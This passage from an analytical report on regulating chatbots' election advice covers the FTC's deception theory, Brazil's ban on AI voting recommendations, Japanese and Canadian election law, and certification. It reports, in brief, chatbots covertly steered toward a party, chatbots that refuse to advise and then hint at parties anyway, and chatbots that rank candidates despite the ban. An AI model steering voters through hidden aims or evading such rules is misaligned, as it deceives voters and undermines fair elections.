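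Sayyed proposes a similar limit, confining the policy to things an investigator can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. He would leave out the quality and viewpoint of advice, because a question about a marriage, for example, has no single accurate answer. He would also apply the policy to every hidden aim, whereas the FTC exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Undisclosed safety limits also keep users from getting what they asked for, so Sayyed thinks the FTC needs evidence that users expect those limits but not other hidden ones.

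### Government purchasing and state attorneys general

The FTC's proposal builds on Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it criticizes ideas including critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism. A supplier can comply by disclosing its ideological judgments, for instance by showing the agency the model's instructions.

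The order binds agencies and, through their contracts, suppliers, who may have to pay the cost of replacing a model that breaks the terms. It doesn't regulate the chatbot that the voter uses at home. Even Public Knowledge and its allies accept that the order may be lawful, because a government can choose what it buys. It could still affect the voter if a provider found it cheaper to train one model for both markets.

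State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer laws, and at least one has used them to question chatbots' political answers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots reportedly placed Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and demanded internal records on how they shaped their answers. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank anyone.

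Bailey's letters did not oblige the companies to change anything, but Missouri law lets the attorney general make court-enforceable demands for documents and then sue. The episode supports the critics' fears about the FTC, because no ranking of presidents on antisemitism is correct in the way that a polling date is. In December 2025 dozens of attorneys general wrote to AI companies with a different aim, mainly to protect vulnerable users from flattering and delusional answers.

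In June 2026 senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act to limit this kind of pressure. It would let AI providers sue federal officials who coerce them into adding, changing or removing generated speech. The bill is not law, and it would not have helped the companies against Missouri because it covers only federal officials.

### Criticising rulers who punish critics

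Governments may influence chatbots without sending a letter. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions on users' posts, published a study of this in July 2026. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the board put seven kinds of political request to ten commercial models from companies including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. A user in Australia asked for things such as critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest.

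The models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in places such as Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States than in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, where the law restricts such criticism. Claude wrote pamphlets against Trump and King Charles III but declined to write them against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. An Australian who wanted to protest in Brisbane against the Saudi government got less help because of speech restrictions in another country.

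The board could not determine the cause. The models may have absorbed the pattern from their training text, or companies may have weighed the legal risks of offending these governments. In a related study published in *Nature* in May, university researchers found that ChatGPT was more evasive about whether China is a democracy when they asked in Chinese. They found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

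Under the FTC's theory, the outcome would depend on the cause of the refusal. If the chatbot had absorbed the pattern from text, it would be a technical limitation. If the company had trained its chatbot to avoid offending the Saudi government and hadn't told users, that would be steering. The exemption for refusing unprotected content would not apply, because American law protects such a pamphlet. However, a user can see a refusal and try another chatbot, while a voter can't tell that a hidden instruction has changed her match.

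### Three providers and one voter

Suppose OpenAI secretly instructs ChatGPT to name Party A as the best match whenever Party A scores within thirty points of the closest party. The voter in the earlier example matches Party A at 62% and Party B at 61%, so she gets the answer an honest chatbot would have given. Another voter matches Party B at 77% and Party A at 52%, so he gets the wrong party. The proposal would cover both answers, because the deception lies in the hidden aim, whether or not the answer is wrong. A court would find his case easier, since ChatGPT told him Party A was his best match when it was not. OpenAI would invoke *Moody* and its right to choose what ChatGPT says, and the FTC would reply that it objects only to the false description.

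If OpenAI puts "We support Party A, and ChatGPT favours it" at the top of each voting answer, the proposal doesn't apply, however lopsided the advice. Grimmelmann's test of honesty gives the same result. But if OpenAI announced its support once, in a blog post, and ChatGPT kept telling voters that it was finding their best match, most of them would never learn of the preference. The FTC would probably treat OpenAI like a provider that had kept its preference secret.

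The proposal's effect on a provider that trains for balance is much harder to predict. In the German test, Gemini recommended the AfD more often than the proximity formula did. If Google retrained the model to name the party less often, AfD supporters would call this bias. If Google aimed for the share of recommendations the formula gave the party, it would be correcting an error and still putting the user's own aim first. If it aimed for the party's share of the vote, it would be putting another goal ahead of the user's wishes, and the proposal would require it to tell the user. The two kinds of training might look almost the same from outside. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that even training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers might break Section 5, so Google could not assume that a fair motive would protect it.

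The proposal would not cover Grok's tilt towards the Communists in Japan unless xAI had intended it. An older FTC rule, which requires companies to have evidence for the factual claims in their advertising, might do more about accidental tilts. A provider would have to test its voting advice before advertising it as reliable, but not if it advertised its product only as a thinking partner.

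## Election law: banning, labelling or certifying voting advice

Election law can restrict voting advice because of its subject and timing, regardless of who gives it or how accurate it is, whereas deception law does not restrict honest advice. Most democracies already regulate leaflets, paid advertisements and calls to voters this way. In 2026 Brazil banned chatbots from recommending candidates, and Japan passed a law on AI images and large platforms, though that law might not cover chatbots.

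### Brazil's ban

In Brazil, judges run the elections. Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice* traces this to widespread fraud before 1930, after which reformers wanted to keep politicians from organising their own contests. The Superior Electoral Tribunal (TSE) settles disputes and issues detailed rules before each election. On 2 March 2026 its judges unanimously changed the rules on campaign advertising. Under TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), companies that offer AI systems may not do any of the following, even if the user asks:

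- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances of parties
- give opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, directly or indirectly, including in automated replies

Two further clauses ban sexual images of candidates and election advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

Justice Nunes Marques, who drafted the resolution, said the ban on recommendations would prevent algorithmic interference in voters' decisions. By that reasoning, an accurate match is as objectionable as a rigged one, because software produces both. A chatbot in Brazil may tell a voter what each party promises on tax, childcare and immigration, but may not add that Party A comes closest to what she wants.

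The ban may also cover voting advice applications. *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election* (Michelotti and Dourado, 2026) quotes the TSE's definition of AI, which includes logic-based systems that produce recommendations. A questionnaire that ranks parties by a fixed formula arguably fits that definition. Michelotti and Dourado worry more about gaps in the resolution, which doesn't define chatbots and does little about small AI companies with no office in Brazil.

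Penalties are another weak point. Fernando Neisser, an election lawyer, told Courthouse News that a TSE resolution can explain how to apply a law but can't create a new penalty or offence. A lawyer quoted in AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) said the court could order a daily fine, but the rule sets no amount and a company could challenge it.

### How chatbots behaved in April and May

Weeks after the rule took effect, AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who the best candidates for 2026 were, and all three ranked them. ChatGPT called Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema "technically" the best options, although Freitas had ruled out running for president. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva ranked between second and fifth. His main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, ranked last or did not appear.

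*Boca de IA* (2026), by the technology and society institute ITS Rio, compares seven chatbots just before the ban and about two months after it. Researchers opened a new free account on each service and started a new conversation for each question. They asked who was the best candidate for president, for governor of five states, and for dealing with crime, health or the economy. The share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66% to 78%. It rose from 0% to 100% for Meta AI and from 17% to 55% for Claude, but fell from 73% to 36% for DeepSeek and from 100% to 82% for Grok.

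Those figures overstate how often the chatbots recommended anyone, because the researchers counted any ordering of candidates as a ranking. Claude, for example, declined to name a best candidate and then discussed the candidates in poll order. The samples were also small. The May percentages are consistent with eleven scored answers per chatbot, with 60 rankings among the 77 answers in total. One different answer would therefore change a chatbot's score by nine points. Meta had replaced its model in April, which may explain the largest jump.

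Some answers did come close to advice. Asked about crime, Grok gave a "practical recommendation" to consider Ronaldo Caiado the candidate with the best proven record. Asked for the best governor of São Paulo, Perplexity named the front-runner and cited his odds on Polymarket, a foreign betting market. In April, Brazil had banned betting contracts on elections. Perplexity also answered a different question from the one asked, since the candidate most likely to win may not be the best.

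### Enforcement before the October vote

On 27 July, TSE (2026) ordered providers with more than five million monthly users in Brazil to file compliance plans by 16 August, seven weeks before the first round of the election. Chatbot providers had to describe the safeguards that stop their systems from recommending a vote and say how often they test those safeguards. The test results stay confidential.

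A provider that missed the deadline got five more working days. After that, the TSE could announce publicly that it had failed to file, demand the information directly and refuse it the registrations that companies need to carry paid political content. Being refused registration would not hurt OpenAI, which doesn't accept political advertising.

OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) describes layers of general safeguards and no single filter for elections. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to be objective, forbids campaigns to use it for mass messaging, detects misuse automatically and has people review flagged cases. These measures mostly address misuse by campaigners rather than voters asking on their own behalf. OpenAI promises to handle requests for rankings and recommendations adequately but doesn't say what an adequate answer is. It also says it trains ChatGPT not to avoid subjects because they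 are politically sensitive. That aim is sensible in general but in tension with a law that forbids certain answers. The plan disclaims responsibility for recommendations that reach users through other companies' apps inside ChatGPT.

In an agreement (MPF, 2026), federal prosecutors committed to reviewing ITS Rio's reports and contacting any provider that broke the rules. By September they were investigating large technology companies and had asked the TSE about its meetings with AI platforms, according to *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026). No fine or suspension for a chatbot's voting advice appears to have become public.

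Chatbots were still making mistakes about the election and sometimes suggesting candidates, according to a study by the campaign group Eko reported in August (Lopes, *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*, 2026). *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* (Nascimento, 2026) argued that Brazil had a rule but no public tests of whether chatbots obeyed it. In September the research centre InternetLab found that AI tools were reinforcing distrust of the electoral system (Mori, *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*, 2026). A ban on recommendations doesn't prevent that harm. That month the TSE launched its own AI assistant to answer questions about voting procedures (Agência Brasil, *TSE cria ferramenta de IA para acesso a informações das eleições*, 2026).

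Two days before the first round of Brazil's election on 4 October, Caparroz (2026) reported in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* on a survey of chatbots by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a university. The chatbots avoided recommending a vote, but 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro put Lula first. Caparroz adds that this order is not a sign of political preference.

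The order still matters under a rule that forbids "prioritising" anyone, because every list puts someone first. Alphabetical order would put Bolsonaro first, while ordering by the party numbers that Brazilians type into the voting machine, 13 for Lula and 22 for Bolsonaro, would put Lula first. Only a random order would favour neither, and a regulator could not tell from a single answer whether the order was random.

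Chatbots thus seem to have stopped making open recommendations by the time Brazilians voted. How much the ban contributed is uncertain, because the university and ITS Rio measured different things and providers replaced their models in the meantime.

### Japan's campaign rules

Japan's Public Offices Election Act allows campaigning only from the day candidates register until the day before the vote, and it limits the number of leaflets. Since 2013 anyone of voting age has been allowed to campaign on websites and social media, but only candidates and parties may do so by email. Japanese courts define campaigning as activity meant to win votes for a particular candidate in a particular election.

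Honestly matching a voter to a party doesn't have that purpose, so it probably isn't campaigning. If a provider's managers secretly instructed their chatbot to favour Party A, they would have that purpose. Any answer the chatbot then gave before the official campaign period or on polling day could break the rules on timing, but prosecutors would first have to find the instruction.

Article 138-3 of the act forbids publishing the progress or results of a popularity poll that predicts who will win office. Offenders face up to two years in prison or a fine of up to ¥300,000. The ban covers polls in which people cast something like a vote, for example on postcards. It does not normally cover opinion polls in which interviewers question a sample, so Japanese newspapers can report who is ahead.

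The answer a chatbot gives a voter isn't a popularity poll either, since nobody voted and only she sees it. A provider would come closer to publishing one if it released a running table of the parties its chatbot named most often, especially if readers took the table for a forecast. Grok would also come closer if it repeated the result of an informal vote among X users in a public reply. No court or ministry appears to have ruled on either case.

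In July 2026 Japan amended its election law, effective 1 March 2027. The amendment provides for labels on AI-made images and requires large platforms to reduce harm to fair elections, but sets no penalties for platforms that don't comply. Draft guidelines followed in October.

There appears to be no official view on whether a chatbot counts as a large platform. Japan's existing platform law, in force since April 2025, covers services that carry users' posts to the general public, such as X and YouTube. If the election law takes the same approach, it would cover Grok's public replies on X but not ChatGPT's private answer to the voter. The labels wouldn't help her in either case, because her answer is text and she already knows an AI wrote it.

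If chatbots did count, the duty would resemble the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, but the EU can fine a company that does nothing, while Japan could only rely on publicity and persuasion.

### Canada's rules on persuasion

A Canadian proposal would bring AI persuasion under the Canada Elections Act. The act already regulates people and groups, other than parties and candidates, who try to influence an election. They must register once they have spent C$500 on regulated activities, report their spending and stay within a limit. Foreign groups may not spend anything. The act's definition of election advertising excludes news, editorials and commentary.

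These rules would suit a chatbot that a campaign group built to argue for Party A. The group pays for it, its aim is clear, and registration would show voters who is behind it. Most of the persuasion experiments, including the one in Canada, also tested this kind of chatbot.

The voter's question is a worse fit, because she asked for the answer and nobody paid for it. Spending is also a poor measure of a chatbot's influence. If an answer cost one cent to produce, a provider could recommend Party A 50,000 times before reaching the C$500 threshold. A Canadian law would need a different trigger, such as a provider's instruction to favour a party. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether honest advice that changes someone's mind counts as persuasion.

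### What providers require of themselves

Most voters depend on the providers' own policies, which vary and can change without notice. Google said in 2024 that it would restrict Gemini's answers to election questions, yet Gemini ranked Brazilian candidates for AFP two years later. Meta AI refused such questions in March 2026 but ranked candidates in every scored answer in May. OpenAI told AFP that ChatGPT is "trained not to favor candidates". It is unclear from this whether ChatGPT may name the party that best fits a voter's wishes, since an adviser can do that without favouring anyone.

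Claude gave the voter in Los Angeles a refusal and then a recommendation, which shows that a company can write a careful policy and still not control how its chatbot applies it from one question to the next. None of these policies gives voters or parties a way to complain to someone outside the company.

### The standards for voting advice applications

Researchers who build and study voting advice applications drew up the Lausanne Declaration in 2013. It says the tools should be open, transparent, impartial and methodologically sound. It also says makers should disclose their funding, explain how they choose which parties to include, and document how they place each party and calculate the result. The declaration is voluntary, and no authority enforces it.

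The better-known tools largely work this way. StemWijzer in the Netherlands asks the parties for their own answers to its statements. Researchers at Kieskompas place the parties based on their published documents and let the parties respond. Eraboto, which the Japanese newspaper Mainichi Shimbun has run since 2007, compares users' answers with candidates' answers to the newspaper's questionnaire.

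Asking the parties lets them correct mistakes before any voter sees them. A tool that works from a fixed list also can't invent a candidate, as Gemini did in Tokyo. But parties have a reason to give popular answers instead of honest ones, so Kieskompas's documents are a useful check.

Published methods also let parties object. In 2019 the German tool Wahl-O-Mat let users compare their answers with only eight parties at a time. Volt, a small party, sued, and a court in Cologne ordered the tool offline days before the European election because the limit put less familiar parties at a disadvantage. The tool returned after the federal agency that runs it agreed to change the comparison. Volt could win because everybody could see the limit, whereas the Dutch parties that chatbots almost never suggested had no comparable rule to challenge.

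### Could a chatbot be certified?

A general chatbot that works out its recommendation in its own way would fail the Lausanne standards. It has no fixed method to publish, and the parties haven't approved its account of their positions. Certification would be more realistic if the provider split the task between the chatbot and ordinary software. The chatbot would talk to the voter and turn her wishes into positions on a scale. The software would then use a published formula to compare them with party positions that the parties had checked, and the chatbot would explain the result.

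The remaining weak point is how the chatbot translates the voter's words into numbers. In the earlier invented example, the voter's wish for a lower consumption tax counts as 9 out of 11, and Party A leads by 62% to 61%. If the chatbot scores it as an 8 instead, Party A's weighted gap on tax grows from 10 to 15 and Party B's shrinks from 30 to 25. Party B then leads by 66% to 57%. A certified chatbot would therefore have to show the voter the numbers, let her correct them, and show her the runner-up.

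An auditor could test the whole system with invented voters. Suppose the standard requires the chatbot to name the closest party, or one within two points of it, for 95% of voters. With 1,000 test voters, chance could move the measured rate by about 1.4 points either way, so a chatbot that scored 90% would clearly fail. The auditor should also check each party separately, because a chatbot could reach 95% overall while never naming a particular small party. Some tests should use vague sentences and follow-up questions, as real users do.

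A chatbot's certificate would expire quickly because its provider can replace the model or rewrite an instruction overnight, whereas StemWijzer's formula stays the same throughout a campaign. Certification would have to cover a named version, with new tests after every change and probably every week before an election. The provider of a general assistant might find this too much trouble and have its chatbot send voters to a tool like StemWijzer instead, which would be a good result where one exists.

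The harder problem is deciding who issues the certificate. A ministry that approved voting advice would have some of the power over political opinion that makes licensing political advisers dangerous. A body of researchers from several universities would be safer, if it published its tests and let every party appeal. Certification could also remain voluntary, so that uncertified chatbots could still give voting advice but not call it certified. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for systems intended to influence votes could later provide some of the same checks.

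### For and against a ban

The best argument for a ban is that nobody has to decide which party suits a voter. A certifier has to choose issues and weights, and each choice helps some parties, whereas a ban applies to every recommendation, whichever party it favours. A ban also stops errors from adding up when one chatbot sends thousands of similar voters to the same party. And it fits the common view that citizens should make up their own minds, although nobody proposes banning advice from friends.

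Foreign ownership strengthens the case for regulating voting advice in many countries. ITS Rio tested seven chatbots, six from American companies and one from a Chinese company. Brazilian candidates may not accept money from any company, yet a single instruction written in San Francisco could change the advice voters get across Brazil. Nobody has shown that a provider has done this in Brazil. But a government may reasonably not want to wait for proof, because the instruction would be secret and the election can't easily be run again.

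But the ban depends on the same companies obeying it. João Victor Archegas, a lawyer at ITS Rio, told Courthouse News that making foreign platforms comply with Brazilian rules is very difficult. Careful companies will obey first, which leaves voters who still want advice with the less careful ones. The ban also can't do much about models that people download and run on their own computers.

A ban deprives some voters of useful help. In the German test, the party Gemini recommended was often closer to people's views than the one they had voted for, and people with little interest in politics gained most. If their chatbot won't advise them, some will read the manifestos, but many will vote from habit, follow a relative or stay at home. The test gave Gemini unusually precise information, so the real loss is probably smaller than its results suggest.

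Chatbots can also give voting advice while refusing to, as in Hungary, where they declined and then pointed to particular parties anyway. Claude's answer in Brazil is a milder case. To stop this, a regulator has to police emphasis and order as well as explicit recommendations, as the TSE's words "directly or indirectly" allow. Taken literally, those words could forbid a chatbot to tell a voter who wants a tax cut that only one party promises it. She could read that fact in a newspaper, and withholding it would hurt both her and the party.

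In the United States the First Amendment would probably defeat a ban like Brazil's, partly for this reason. Courts applying the European Convention on Human Rights would ask whether a milder measure could protect the election. A duty to name several parties, show how close they are and publish test results would give voters more information and reduce the provider's influence. The case for a complete ban is strongest where providers refuse to let anyone test their chatbots.
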